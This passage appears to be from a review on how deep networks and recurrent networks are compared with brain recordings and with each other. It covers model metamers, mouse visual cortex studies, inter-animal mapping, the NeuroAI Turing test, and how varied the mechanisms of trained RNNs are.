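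Bowers and colleagues conclude that experimenters should vary one property at a time, as psychologists studying vision have done for decades, and check whether the network responds as people do. In their reading, networks reproduce almost none of those psychologists' results. For example, many networks classify a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin as an elephant, whereas people see a cat. Later experiments showed directly that stimulus confounds can mislead RSA.

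The journal published replies alongside the article. Golan, Taylor and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. If one network relies on texture, they said, this counts against that network, and researchers can build another that does not. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, some of whom made Brain-Score, replied that the critics offered no alternative model that takes in images and does better. They proposed turning the psychological experiments into further tests and scoring every model on all of them.

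The replies answer the claim that researchers should give up on deep networks, but they largely concede the point about photographs, since adding controlled experiments to the benchmark makes sense only if the existing tests leave something out. The face-patch recordings support Bowers and colleagues on this point, because networks with high accuracy responded to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded to faces and objects. But Yamins and colleagues placed their objects on unrelated backgrounds, so background cues cannot explain the 2014 result, although shape and texture still varied together.

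### Model metamers

Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but an observer cannot tell them apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used the idea to find out what networks ignore. They started with noise and adjusted it step by step until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural image $x$. In effect, they searched for

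$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\,\|f(z) - f(x)\|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's response. They kept only results that the network placed in the same category as the original. If the network ignores the same differences as people do, then people should also recognise the object in $x'$.

People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, but many of those from late layers looked to them like noise or meaningless patterns. This held for networks trained with and without labels, and for networks trained on sound as well as vision. Training networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, made their metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap between people and networks. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of what a network discards is therefore specific to that network and not required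 by the task.

A network's score on the usual brain comparisons did not predict how recognisable its metamers were to people, because those comparisons use only a limited set of natural or rendered pictures. A network can arrange these pictures much as IT does and still treat a photograph and a patch of noise as the same, and the comparisons would miss the error. Generating metamers is a deliberate search for such errors. However, the evidence comes from human perception, and the study did not include recordings of IT neurons' responses to the metamers.

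### Training networks to match the brain

Gokce and colleagues tested whether making a network more like the brain improves its vision, using networks already trained on ImageNet. They fitted a regression to neural recordings, froze it, and then adjusted the network so that the frozen regression predicted the recordings better, while continuing to train on ImageNet. For one small network, the average neural score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains mostly carried over to other data sets, and mismatching pictures and responses greatly reduced the neural score. So the network learned something real, but very little, about visual cortex, and this did not help it recognise objects.

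Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, had obtained a more encouraging result with CCA. An earlier method had trained a network to make its table of similarities between pictures more like the brain's. Pirlot and colleagues objected that this forces a whole layer to match about 100 neurons that see only part of the image, and gives noisy neurons as much weight as reliable ones. CCA can assign different weights to individual neurons and to individual units in the network. To allow for nonlinear relationships as well, they used deep CCA, which passes each set of responses through its own small network before computing the canonical correlations. The two small networks are trained to maximize those correlations.

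The main network had four convolutional layers, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. Training minimised

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{class}} - \frac{\lambda}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\rho_i,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification error and the $\rho_i$ are ten canonical correlations between the network's V1 layer and recordings from V1 in three anaesthetised monkeys. The monkeys had seen 956 images, including photographs and simple gratings. The classification task used different pictures, from a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes called CIFAR-100.

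With $\lambda = 0.5$, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% for the earlier method. The network's mistakes were also closer to the right answer. It chose a class from the right group, such as small mammals, 64.5% of the time, up from 59%.

In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the recordings so that each response was paired with the wrong image. The best accuracy was still within 0.4 percentage points of the result with the correct pairing, and random numbers did nearly as well. At most a small part of the 4.9-point improvement therefore came from how V1 responds to particular images.

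The flexibility of deep CCA may explain why meaningless data worked. The method computed ten correlations from batches of 50 images. By the formula for independent noise, ordinary CCA would find a top correlation of about 0.8 in such a batch, and the small networks, with three layers of 1,024 units each, could learn to fit the wrong pairings even more closely. The penalty would then mainly keep the main network from overfitting its training images, as many other penalties do. That would also be consistent with the results for ResNet-50, a stronger network with less to gain. Its accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 68.6%, and larger values of $\lambda$ lowered it.

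Robustness depended more on the real recordings. The team altered test images with a one-step adversarial attack, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the error. Against weak and moderate attacks, networks trained with the correct pairing kept more of their accuracy than those trained with shuffled responses, which had been almost equally accurate on unaltered images. This is better evidence that the content of V1's responses helped. But the advantage disappeared under strong attacks, where networks trained with random numbers did better. The researchers also didn't test attacks that take many small steps, which are usually harder to resist and would better test whether the protection is real.

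## Mouse visual cortex and the standard set by other animals

Networks trained to recognise objects predict monkey visual cortex fairly well, but their results in mice are less consistent. Mice have blurry vision, and nobody knows whether they sort what they see into anything like ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An early study using SVCCA matched every mouse visual area to the middle of an object-recognition network and found little sign of a hierarchy. Later work showed that this network fits the mouse poorly, which weakens that conclusion. Some of the researchers who built better networks for the mouse later proposed a different standard, judging all such models against how well one animal's neurons predict another's.

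### Placing mouse areas inside a network

In *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019) used the Allen Brain Observatory, a public survey of mouse visual cortex with calcium-imaging recordings of nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 mice. The recordings cover V1 and five higher areas (LM, AL, RL, AM and PM). The mice saw 118 natural photographs for a quarter of a second each. The team averaged each neuron's responses over repeats and pooled neurons from different mice into one response matrix per area.

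The comparison network was VGG16, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The team showed it the same photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels to imitate the mouse's eyesight, and compared each brain area with every layer. The best-matching layer gave the area's "pseudo-depth",

$$d^* = \arg\max_i M(X, Y_i),$$

where $X$ is the area's response matrix, $Y_i$ is that of layer $i$, and $M$ is the similarity measure. An area that only detects edges should match an early layer, and an area that responds to complex features should match a later one.

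Shi and colleagues used two measures: a form of RSA with Spearman's rank correlation, and SVCCA with 40 components on each side, averaged over all 40 canonical correlations. They had to reduce the number of dimensions because there were more neurons than photographs, but 40 components are still a lot for 118 photographs. At that ratio, the large-sample theory for independent noise predicts a mean canonical correlation of about 0.52 for unrelated data, with the largest near 0.95. This inflation affects all layers equally, so it does not favour any depth, but it shrinks the differences between layers. They plotted a shuffled baseline and present all their scores as curves, without numerical values.

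To find out how many neurons such a comparison needs, the team used VGG16 as a stand-in for the brain. They took a random sample of units from one layer and compared it with every complete layer. Small samples severely lowered the scores, but with 2,000 units the scores were close to those for the whole layer. The best-matching layer stopped changing at about 1,000 units. Units from VGG19, a related, slightly deeper network, gave similar results. About 120 photographs were enough to identify the correct layer, whichever photographs the team chose. For the mouse data, they drew the same number of neurons from each area so that areas with more recorded neurons had no advantage. But they drew with replacement, so a sample from a small group could include the same neuron several times, and the repeats added no information.

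These tests were easy because a layer of VGG16 has a perfect match in VGG16. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, also objected that network units are noiseless, whereas mouse neurons are unreliable and change their activity when the animal runs or becomes more alert. The team responded by resampling the trials, and the RSA results held up. After another reviewer questioned the choice of VGG16, the team repeated the RSA comparisons with other networks and found the same overall pattern.

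All six areas matched the middle layers best, even V1, which standard models describe as an edge detector. V1 matched earlier layers than the other areas did, and the others had no clear order. Shi and colleagues concluded that after V1 the mouse visual system works largely in parallel, unlike the chain of areas in the monkey's ventral stream. Anatomists had also described the mouse hierarchy as fairly flat. AM and RL had the lowest scores, and the team suggested that these areas do something other than extract features for recognising objects.

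Some of these differences have simpler explanations. V1 neurons respond to smaller parts of the scene than neurons in the other areas, just as units in early network layers respond to smaller parts than units in later layers. When the team enlarged the photographs, SVCCA matched the mouse areas to later layers, so V1's early position under SVCCA may partly reflect the size of the region each neuron responds to. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) note in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* that the microscope's field of view in RL straddled the border with somatosensory cortex. Some of the neurons recorded there may therefore have been responding to touch.

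### Untrained, shallow and self-supervised networks

In *How Well Do Deep Neural Networks Trained on Object Recognition*, Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a convolutional network trained on object recognition to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in four visual areas of the mouse. The same network with random weights predicted them equally well, so the training did not improve the predictions.

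*Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* (Conwell, Mayo and colleagues, 2021) examined how general this result was. It compared trained and untrained versions of 91 architectures against 6,619 reliable neurons from the Allen survey, excluding neurons strongly affected by the mouse's running. With regression, the untrained version scored as well as or better than the trained one in 17 architectures, including VGG16, but with RSA the trained version always scored higher. Transformers and other networks without convolution gained the most from training. This suggests that much of an untrained network's usefulness comes from convolution itself, because the later layers of a convolutional network respond to larger and more complicated patterns even when its filters are random.

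Nayebi and colleagues then looked for a network that matched mouse visual cortex better. They used recordings from Neuropixels, thin probes that pick up spikes from many neurons at once, and predicted 1,731 neurons' responses to the same 118 photographs. They varied the image resolution, the architecture and the training objective. The most successful objective was contrastive learning, in which the network learns without labels to respond similarly to altered versions of one picture and differently to other pictures.

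| Network | Training | Image width in pixels | Noise-corrected predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Object labels | 224 | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | Object labels | 64 | 33.2% |
| Three shallow networks | None | 64 | 32.8–33.7% |
| MouseNet | Object labels | 64 | 31.1% |
| AlexNet | Object labels | 64 | 37.3% |
| AlexNet | Contrastive | 64 | 41.3% |
| ResNet-101 | Contrastive | 64 | 39.9% |

Lowering the resolution added 7 points to VGG16's score. Switching to AlexNet, an older and shallower network, added another 4, and contrastive training added 4 more. AlexNet's first four layers gave the best match. But the evidence that mouse vision needs a shallow network is weaker than the evidence about resolution and training, because ResNet-101, with about 100 layers, scored nearly as well. MouseNet, which Shi, Tripp and colleagues based on the anatomy of mouse visual cortex, scored slightly below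 the untrained shallow networks.

These results undermine pseudo-depth as a measure of complexity. If a random VGG16 predicts mouse neurons as well as a trained one, a match with its middle layers may reflect how much of the image each unit there receives input from, and how many processing steps come before it, rather than the features it has learned. If a network fits poorly, its neighbouring layers could also have scores so similar that they hide a real order among the higher areas. The first problem affects the RSA half of the 2019 study less, because training always improved the match under RSA.

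Conwell and colleagues did find signs of a hierarchy in the same survey. For each area, they recorded the depth of each network's best-matching layer. Areas that physiologists place later tended to match later layers, and every significant difference ran in the expected direction. But the effect was tiny. Kendall's W, which measures how far the networks agree on the order of the areas, was 0.04 for regression and 0.06 for RSA, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The comparisons are compatible with a shallow hierarchy that starts at V1, but they cannot establish the order of the areas above it. The evidence for a flat hierarchy is mostly anatomical.

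### How one brain maps onto another

Conwell and colleagues also predicted each neuron's responses from the neurons of all the other mice, using the same regression as for the networks. On average, the best networks' correlations were only 0.10 below those of the other mice, but 0.73 below the neurons' split-half reliability of about 0.9. These differences imply correlations of roughly 0.17 for the networks and 0.27 for the other mice.

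Using other animals as a reference requires a way to map one brain's responses onto another's. Pairing neurons one to one may be too strict, since no two animals have the same neurons, while a very flexible mapping could make different areas look alike. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the mapping by comparing animals with each other. Its inter-animal transform class is the smallest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, as one-to-one pairings are of linear maps. Researchers then use the same class of functions to map between a network and a brain, in both directions, to test whether the network could pass as another member of the species.

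Taken literally, the smallest set for ten mice would contain just the best map for each pair of them, and it would be no use for a new mouse or a network. In practice, Thobani and colleagues compare a few familiar families of functions. They check how well each family predicts the same area in another subject and how well it keeps different areas apart. For the second check they use a silhouette score,

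$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects and $b$ the average dissimilarity to other areas. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the score is 0.75. A mapping that is too strict might raise these to 0.8 and 0.9, for a score of 0.11, because it no longer recognises the same area in another animal. One that is too flexible might lower them to 0.1 and 0.2, for a score of 0.5.

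They first tried this on copies of one network trained from different random seeds. Linear regression between the same layers of two copies worked only moderately well, although the units' inputs were almost linearly related. Each unit turned its input into an output with the softplus function, $f(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$, which flattens low values. Suppose two units in one copy have inputs $u$ and $v$, and a unit in the other copy has input $u + v$. Raising $v$ from $-2$ to 0 increases the second unit's output by 0.57. The third unit's output rises by 1.43 if $u = 2$ but by only 0.11 if $u = -2$, so no fixed weight on the second unit can predict both increases.

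The remedy is to undo the nonlinearity, apply a linear map $A$ and then restore the nonlinearity:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(A f^{-1}(x)\big).$$

Thobani and colleagues call this the zippering transform. It predicted the other copies almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples. It separated the layers better than that network, linear regression, or soft matching, which is a relaxed form of one-to-one pairing.

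In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the transform also predicted held-out animals best, and soft matching did worst. In human brain scans, ridge regression did best and the transform gave no further benefit, perhaps because each measurement averages over too many neurons for the nonlinearity to show.

Thobani and colleagues compared networks trained with and without a penalty that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do. Predicting the brain from the networks barely separated them, but predicting the networks from the brain separated them strongly and favoured those with a moderate penalty. This reverse direction can expose features in a network that the brain lacks, which ordinary regression from network to brain ignores. It can also give a good network a low score when the recording includes too few neurons to predict everything in it,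 a problem the researchers leave for future work. They also concede that differences between random seeds may poorly represent differences between real animals.

### The NeuroAI Turing test

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, turn the comparison between animals into a pass mark. Alan Turing's original test requires a machine's behaviour to be indistinguishable from a person's. Feather and colleagues add that a network's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than one brain differs from another. For a distance $M$, animals' responses $X_i$ and a network's responses $Y$, they collect two sets of values:

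$$\Delta_{\text{brain}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(Y, X_i)\}.$$

The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the network's distances are not systematically larger. Researchers can use any noise-corrected measure, but the paper recommends the strictest mapping that suits the scientific question. Earlier comparisons of motor cortex between monkeys used a similar reference but set no formal threshold for passing.

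By this standard, networks have reached about 90% of the consistency between animals in commonly used recordings from monkey IT and in mouse visual cortex. They remain far behind in a frontal area of the monkey brain and in human auditory cortex. Feather and colleagues take the high figures as a sign that those data sets leave little room for improvement and that the field needs harder ones.

The statistical part of the test is lenient when there are few animals. With three monkeys and a symmetric distance, each set has only three values. Even if the network is further from every monkey than any two monkeys are from each other, a one-sided rank test gives $p = 0.05$, so the network still passes this part at the usual threshold. The overall result then depends on the second condition, the direct comparison of distances. The values within a set also share animals, which violates the standard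 tests' assumption of independence.

A sparse or noisy recording also lowers the standard. In Nayebi and colleagues' data, AlexNet scores 41.3%, about 90% of the consistency between mice, which must therefore be around 46%. The probes had recorded only 162 to 442 neurons per area, and when the team extrapolated to larger samples, the consistency between mice rose towards 100%. The network predicts each neuron separately, so recording more neurons would not raise its score in the same way, and a network that nearly meets the standard today could end up less than halfway to it. Feather and colleagues reply that this is a fault of the data, not the test, and advise researchers to measure how the standard changes with the numbers of neurons, stimuli and repeats. This is sound advice, but a pass is hard to interpret until someone has followed it.

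Better recordings would not remove real differences between individuals, and many of these differences may have nothing to do with how vision works. Suppose each animal's response is the sum of a signal that all animals share and an equally strong signal of its own. Two animals' responses then correlate at 0.5. A network that captures the shared signal perfectly would correlate with each animal at 0.71. A network that captures only half of the shared signal's variance would correlate at 0.5, which is enough to meet the standard set by other animals. Feather and colleagues recognise that a network can beat this standard by resembling an average brain.

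### Patterns across nineteen brain regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* adds a stricter requirement. It compares 47 networks trained on images or videos with 19 visual brain regions, using functional MRI from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Several quite different networks tied for the best score in most regions, so the researchers looked for a way to tell them apart.

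They compared one person's activity in a region, such as V1, with activity in all 19 regions of another person's brain and scored each similarity. These 19 scores form the region's alignment pattern. V1 should resemble another person's V1 and V2 more than it resembles regions far along the visual system. They then computed the same scores for the network layer that best matched V1 and correlated the two patterns. The brain regions' patterns were highly consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six regions, they also matched the density of nerve-fibre connections, estimated from scans of 1,065 other people, better than chance.

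No network's patterns matched the human patterns as well as people's patterns matched one another. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on unlabelled video, had the highest overall scores under both RSA and linear predictivity, but for many regions its patterns were among the least like the human ones. When a network had to rank near the top on both score and pattern, V-JEPA 2 was ruled out for most regions. A network layer can score well against V1 because it contains a broad mix of features, but it will then also resemble regions that V1 does not.

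The study's figures show the problem with a weak reference. The largest V-JEPA 2 network had an RSA score of 0.22 for V1 and 0.20 for V6, a region outside the ventral stream. These scores are 57% and 86% of the similarity between pairs of people. The network looks much closer to human V6 than to V1 only because people's V6 scans agree less with one another, at about 0.23 compared with 0.39 for V1. The researchers suggest that a better target might be the considerably higher similarity between the average of nine people and the tenth, since averaging removes much of the noise.

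Each functional MRI measurement pools a very large number of neurons, so a network could reproduce the pattern of a region without resembling its individual cells. Blurring between neighbouring regions could also make different subjects' patterns more alike, and networks don't have this blur. Single-neuron recordings from many areas, such as the Allen survey, would allow a test without this problem.

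### Inside a network fitted to mouse neurons

Researchers trained all the networks discussed so far on a visual task and only afterwards compared them with brain data. They can instead train a network to predict the recordings directly. One such "foundation model", trained on the responses of many mice to natural videos, predicts the activity of mouse neurons better than earlier models. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model's processing stages resemble the mouse's visual system.

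The network has a ten-layer convolutional encoder, a recurrent stage and a readout fitted separately to each mouse. The team showed it drifting gratings and moving dot patterns, and compared its units with existing recordings from mouse retina and V1. They averaged the scores from RSA, CCA, linear predictivity and DSA.

| Compared with | Encoder layers | Recurrent stage | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
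| Retina | 0.26–0.33 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| V1 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The recurrent stage was closest to both. The encoder did not resemble the retina, even though it comes first. It included a group of units that stayed active whatever the stimulus, and the retina has no such cells. Neurons in V1 vary smoothly in how they respond, but the readout units fell into separate clusters, each made up almost entirely of copies of one filter with nearly identical responses. The final output combined these clusters into a smooth range of responses again, although many of its units responded too briefly.

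Bertram and colleagues conclude that the recurrent stage learns useful features of moving images, and that the readout fits the neurons by combining many specialised filters. A network can therefore predict neurons well through steps that look unlike the brain's, even when it was trained to predict those neurons. The study covers one network and a narrow set of stimuli, and the four scores are on different scales, so their average is only a rough guide.

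One of the four was also misleading. DSA rated the first encoder layer as highly similar to the biological recordings, but that layer's activity traced smooth paths only because the drifting gratings repeat, which makes the filters' responses cycle in a loop.

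## Thousands of recurrent networks trained on the same tasks

Researchers can check a similarity score between two artificial networks against the networks' mechanisms, which they cannot do for a brain. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of RNNs on three tasks and compared them using SVCCA and their fixed points. The SVCCA scores depended heavily on the type of network, while the fixed points were mostly arranged the same way. Later studies found tasks on which the networks' mechanisms also vary.

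### 2,880 networks per task

The team used four architectures. The simplest, called vanilla, computes its new state directly from the old state and the input. The other three are the update-gate RNN, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). These have gates, which are learned signals that control how much of its old state each unit keeps. In the update-gate RNN, for example,

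$$h_t = g_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t)\,c_t,$$

where $h_t$ is a unit's state, $c_t$ is a candidate for its new state, and the gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1.

Each of the four architectures used either the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) or the rectified linear function (ReLU) as its activation function. Combining these with three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights gave 96 configurations. The team tuned the learning settings separately for each configuration and trained it from 30 random seeds, producing 2,880 networks per task.

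In the memory task, pulses of +1 or −1 arrived at random on three channels, and each of three outputs had to hold the latest pulse from its own channel. In the sine-wave task, a constant input set the frequency of the wave that the network had to produce. In context-dependent integration, the network received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to report the running total of only the cued signal. The LSTM with ReLU did not learn the sine-wave task properly, so the team excluded it, leaving 2,520 networks for that task.

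### Graphs of fixed points

For the first comparison, the researchers gave pairs of networks the same inputs and ran SVCCA, keeping about 95% of each network's variance. The SVCCA distance between two networks is one minus their mean canonical correlation. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to place the networks on a flat map whose distances approximate the SVCCA distances, so networks with similar activity form clusters. CKA gave similar clusters.

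The second comparison uses only the fixed points, not the shape of the activity. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times a small distance from each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The results form a graph in which each node is a fixed point and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one to another. A stable fixed point has only an arrow back to itself, while an unstable one has arrows to at least two nearby stable points.

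A network that remembers a single bit could have stable points for −1 and +1 and an unstable point between them. With the points in that order from left to right, its graph corresponds to the table

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the middle point of another network led to −1 in 60% of runs, its middle row would be 0.6, 0, 0.4. The Euclidean distance between the two tables would then be $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or 0.14. To keep the rows in the same order across networks, the researchers sorted the fixed points by the network's output at each. The tables must also be the same size, so they discarded the networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, which were fewer than 10% of the total.

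### Different shapes, similar fixed points

| Task | Fixed points | Clusters by SVCCA distance | Clusters by fixed-point graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | Eight stable points, one per combination of outputs, with unstable points between them | Architecture and activation function | Very similar across both |
| Sine wave | One for each frequency, in the middle of a loop | Architecture and activation function | None |
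| Context-dependent integration | A line of approximate fixed points for each cue | Architecture and activation function | Activation function, but not strongly architecture |

For integration, the graph linked each fixed point to its nearest neighbours instead of recording transitions.

The team also examined how small deviations from the fixed points evolved. In the sine-wave networks, the one oscillating mode near each fixed point had roughly the frequency specified by the input. In the integration networks, the useful modes had eigenvalues near 1, so they kept their value from one step to the next and could hold a running total. The vanilla networks used a single such mode, while the gated networks spread the total over many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues consider these essentially the same strategy, but the difference would matter to a neuroscientist who wanted to know how many dimensions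 a brain area uses.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is uneven and rests largely on the maps, which one NeurIPS reviewer called qualitative support. Another reviewer suspected that the tasks permit only one strategy, which would make the shared fixed points unsurprising. This objection is most serious for the sine-wave task, because a graph with one node per frequency has no transitions that could differ between networks. Discarding networks with an unusual number of fixed points also removed those whose graphs differed most clearly, though these discarded networks made up less than a tenth of the total.

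### When an untrained network scores higher

In a final test, Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave the inputs of the integration task to trained and untrained vanilla networks. One trained tanh network had a mean canonical correlation of 0.72 with a trained ReLU network, but 0.80 with an untrained tanh network and 0.81 with an untrained ReLU network. On average across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were more similar to each other than to the tanh networks.

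The individual scores come from one chosen example, but they show that SVCCA can give a higher score to a network that cannot do the task than to one that can. The shared inputs probably explain part of this, as they did for the untrained network in the 2015 reaching study. When inputs are simple, an untrained network carries only a few signals, and a trained network will carry most of them too.

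CCA can also make the opposite error and give a low score to two networks that do the same thing, because their activity can have different shapes. Suppose that each network stores a running total $s$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, as a position along a curved line. The first carries the signals $s$ and $s^2$, and the second carries $s$ and $s^3$. Both can hold any total in this range and output it as a weighted sum of their signals. But $s^2$ is uncorrelated with both signals in the second network, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is only 0.5. CCA can undo a linear stretch of the data but not the bending caused by a change of activation function.

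A network may share a computation with a brain even if their similarity score is low, and a high score may come from the choice of activation function. To separate these effects, researchers could test each hypothesis with several architectures and activation functions, and compare each trained network with an untrained one of the same design.

Finding shared fixed points in a brain would not favour one network design over another. If networks of every design develop the same property, the task probably requires it, and we should expect to find it in any brain that performs the task. Only properties that differ between designs can favour one of them. SVCCA is sensitive to such properties, but it is hard to work out which of the many design choices produced a match.

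### Tasks with several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that networks differing only in size and random starting weights learned very different mechanisms. The network in their simplest example had two units and four weights. Its state started at $(1, 0)$ and had to be at $(0, 1)$ ten time units later. Among 10,000 trained networks, some settled at a stable fixed point near the target, some circled through it repeatedly, and others passed through it once and then decayed to zero. The training error depended only on the final state, so it could not distinguish these mechanisms.

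The team then trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In interval reproduction, a network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, and must respond after Set with a delay equal to the time between them. One network moved through separate regions of its state space before and after Set, while another followed the same path in both periods. The second network began counting down from the longest trained interval at Ready, and Set moved it back to an earlier point on the path. When the researchers delayed Set beyond the trained range, this network responded before Set arrived.

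In delayed discrimination, the network compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse at a nearly fixed point, while others stored it in a continuing oscillation. Both kinds performed well on trained delays. With larger pulses and longer delays, the output of an oscillating network also began to oscillate.

To classify the mechanisms, Turner and colleagues ran every network for a long time after many combinations of inputs and merged states with the same output, past and future. The result is again a graph, but its nodes can represent oscillations and passing states as well as fixed points. Four graphs covered 93% of the networks trained on interval reproduction. A classifier that used only activity from trained trials predicted a network's graph better than chance, but it confused the two most common types, which differ only in what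 happens after the response. Neural recordings from trained trials would also miss this difference.

Architecture affected which mechanisms appeared. The most common mechanism among GRU networks did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks, but other mechanisms appeared in vanilla, GRU and LSTM networks alike.

These results are consistent with the 2019 study where the two overlap. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on context-dependent integration, and those networks differed in degree rather than in kind. Turner and colleagues suggest that the 2019 tasks produced shared mechanisms because the output had to be informative at every moment, whereas their own tasks required an informative output only at the end of each trial.

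Networks trained on a task that constrains their output continuously can still solve it in different ways if the constraint is loose. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch their average activity between four frequency bands, ranging from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles per second. Training rewarded the share of power in the right band and did not require a particular waveform. Some switches brought in different units, and some shifted the network's average activity towards another unstable fixed point. In others, the units changed their relative timing so that one frequency cancelled out in the average. The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs. This suggests that how much mechanisms vary depends on how detailed the required output is, as well as on how often the network has to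 produce it.

### What makes networks converge

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested several influences on how much trained networks differ. They used 3,400 networks and four tasks, which were remembering pulses, delayed discrimination, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks to the same low error. They then compared the networks' dynamics with DSA and their weights with a distance that ignores the order of the units. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

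| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. The results for dynamics support Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which proposes that harder tasks have fewer solutions. For example, when networks doing delayed discrimination also had to output the size of the difference, they developed additional lines of fixed points that made the networks' activity more alike.

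Feature learning is the extent to which training reorganises a network's internal activity. With little feature learning, a network keeps most of its random initial activity and learns to use it, so two such networks differ because their starting weights differ. To strengthen feature learning, Huang and colleagues divided the output by a larger constant, so that the internal weights had to change more to produce the same output. Weak feature learning may also help explain the poor match of the unregularized network of 2015, which began with large random weights.

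The effect of size depends on feature learning. In ordinary training, a larger network tends to reorganise less, which can make the dynamics more varied, so the researchers held feature learning constant as they made the networks larger.

Networks with more similar dynamics often had less similar weights, so a match in dynamics between a network and a brain is poor evidence that their connections match. A match in dynamics also does not guarantee that they will behave the same way in new conditions. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on training trials but their errors more varied on longer trials, possibly because the networks had overfitted the training trials.

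The networks that were more alike were still not identical. Huang and colleagues split the activity of single networks in two and measured the DSA distance between the halves, which should be zero apart from sampling error. Distances between different networks were about ten times larger on average. The team used the same DSA settings throughout each task, so distances can be compared within a task but not between tasks.

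Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with SVCCA, and the same four changes had no consistent effect on its scores. A training method that makes dynamics converge can therefore leave the SVCCA score unchanged or lower it. The team expected this, because SVCCA compares only states and not, as DSA does, the rules that link one state to the next.

### Memory without stable fixed points

Even on tasks where networks normally converge, other solutions exist. In the study of reaching across animals, a penalty on canonical correlations had produced networks with similar movements but different activity. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a similar idea to look for different mechanisms. They trained a reference network, then a second one with a penalty on how well its activity linearly predicted the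 reference's. A third network was penalized for predicting either of the first two. The penalty excluded activity that directly drives the output, since all successful networks must share it.

Qian and Pehlevan penalize how well the new network predicts the reference. If they penalized the reverse prediction, the new network could avoid the penalty by copying the reference and adding a large irrelevant signal. Suppose the copied signal has variance 1 and the irrelevant one has variance 99. The reference would then predict only 1% of the new network's variance, and linear CKA would be about 0.01, although the new network contains the whole of the old solution. The new network would still predict the reference perfectly, so the penalty they chose would still apply.

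The three tasks were context-dependent integration, three-bit memory, and remembering an angle during a delay. For comparison, 40 standard networks were trained per task with different seeds and sizes of starting weights. All of them developed the usual lines, cubes or rings of fixed points. Each network's activity also predicted the others' almost perfectly. This is consistent with the 2019 clusters, since the networks all had the same architecture and activation function.

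The penalized networks still had fixed points, but did not store information by settling at stable ones. In the integration task, their activity oscillated, and the shape of the oscillation indicated which signal the network was tracking. In the memory task, one network had no stable points at any of the eight output states, and another had an unstable fixed point at each. When networks had to remember an angle, the pattern of activity that represented it rotated throughout the delay.

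The penalized networks usually performed worse than standard ones under the training conditions, but they did better in some difficult conditions. For example, one remembered angles more accurately than the standard networks when the input was very noisy and the delay took up most of the trial. The study analysed only two penalized networks per task, so it shows that other solutions exist but not how common they are.

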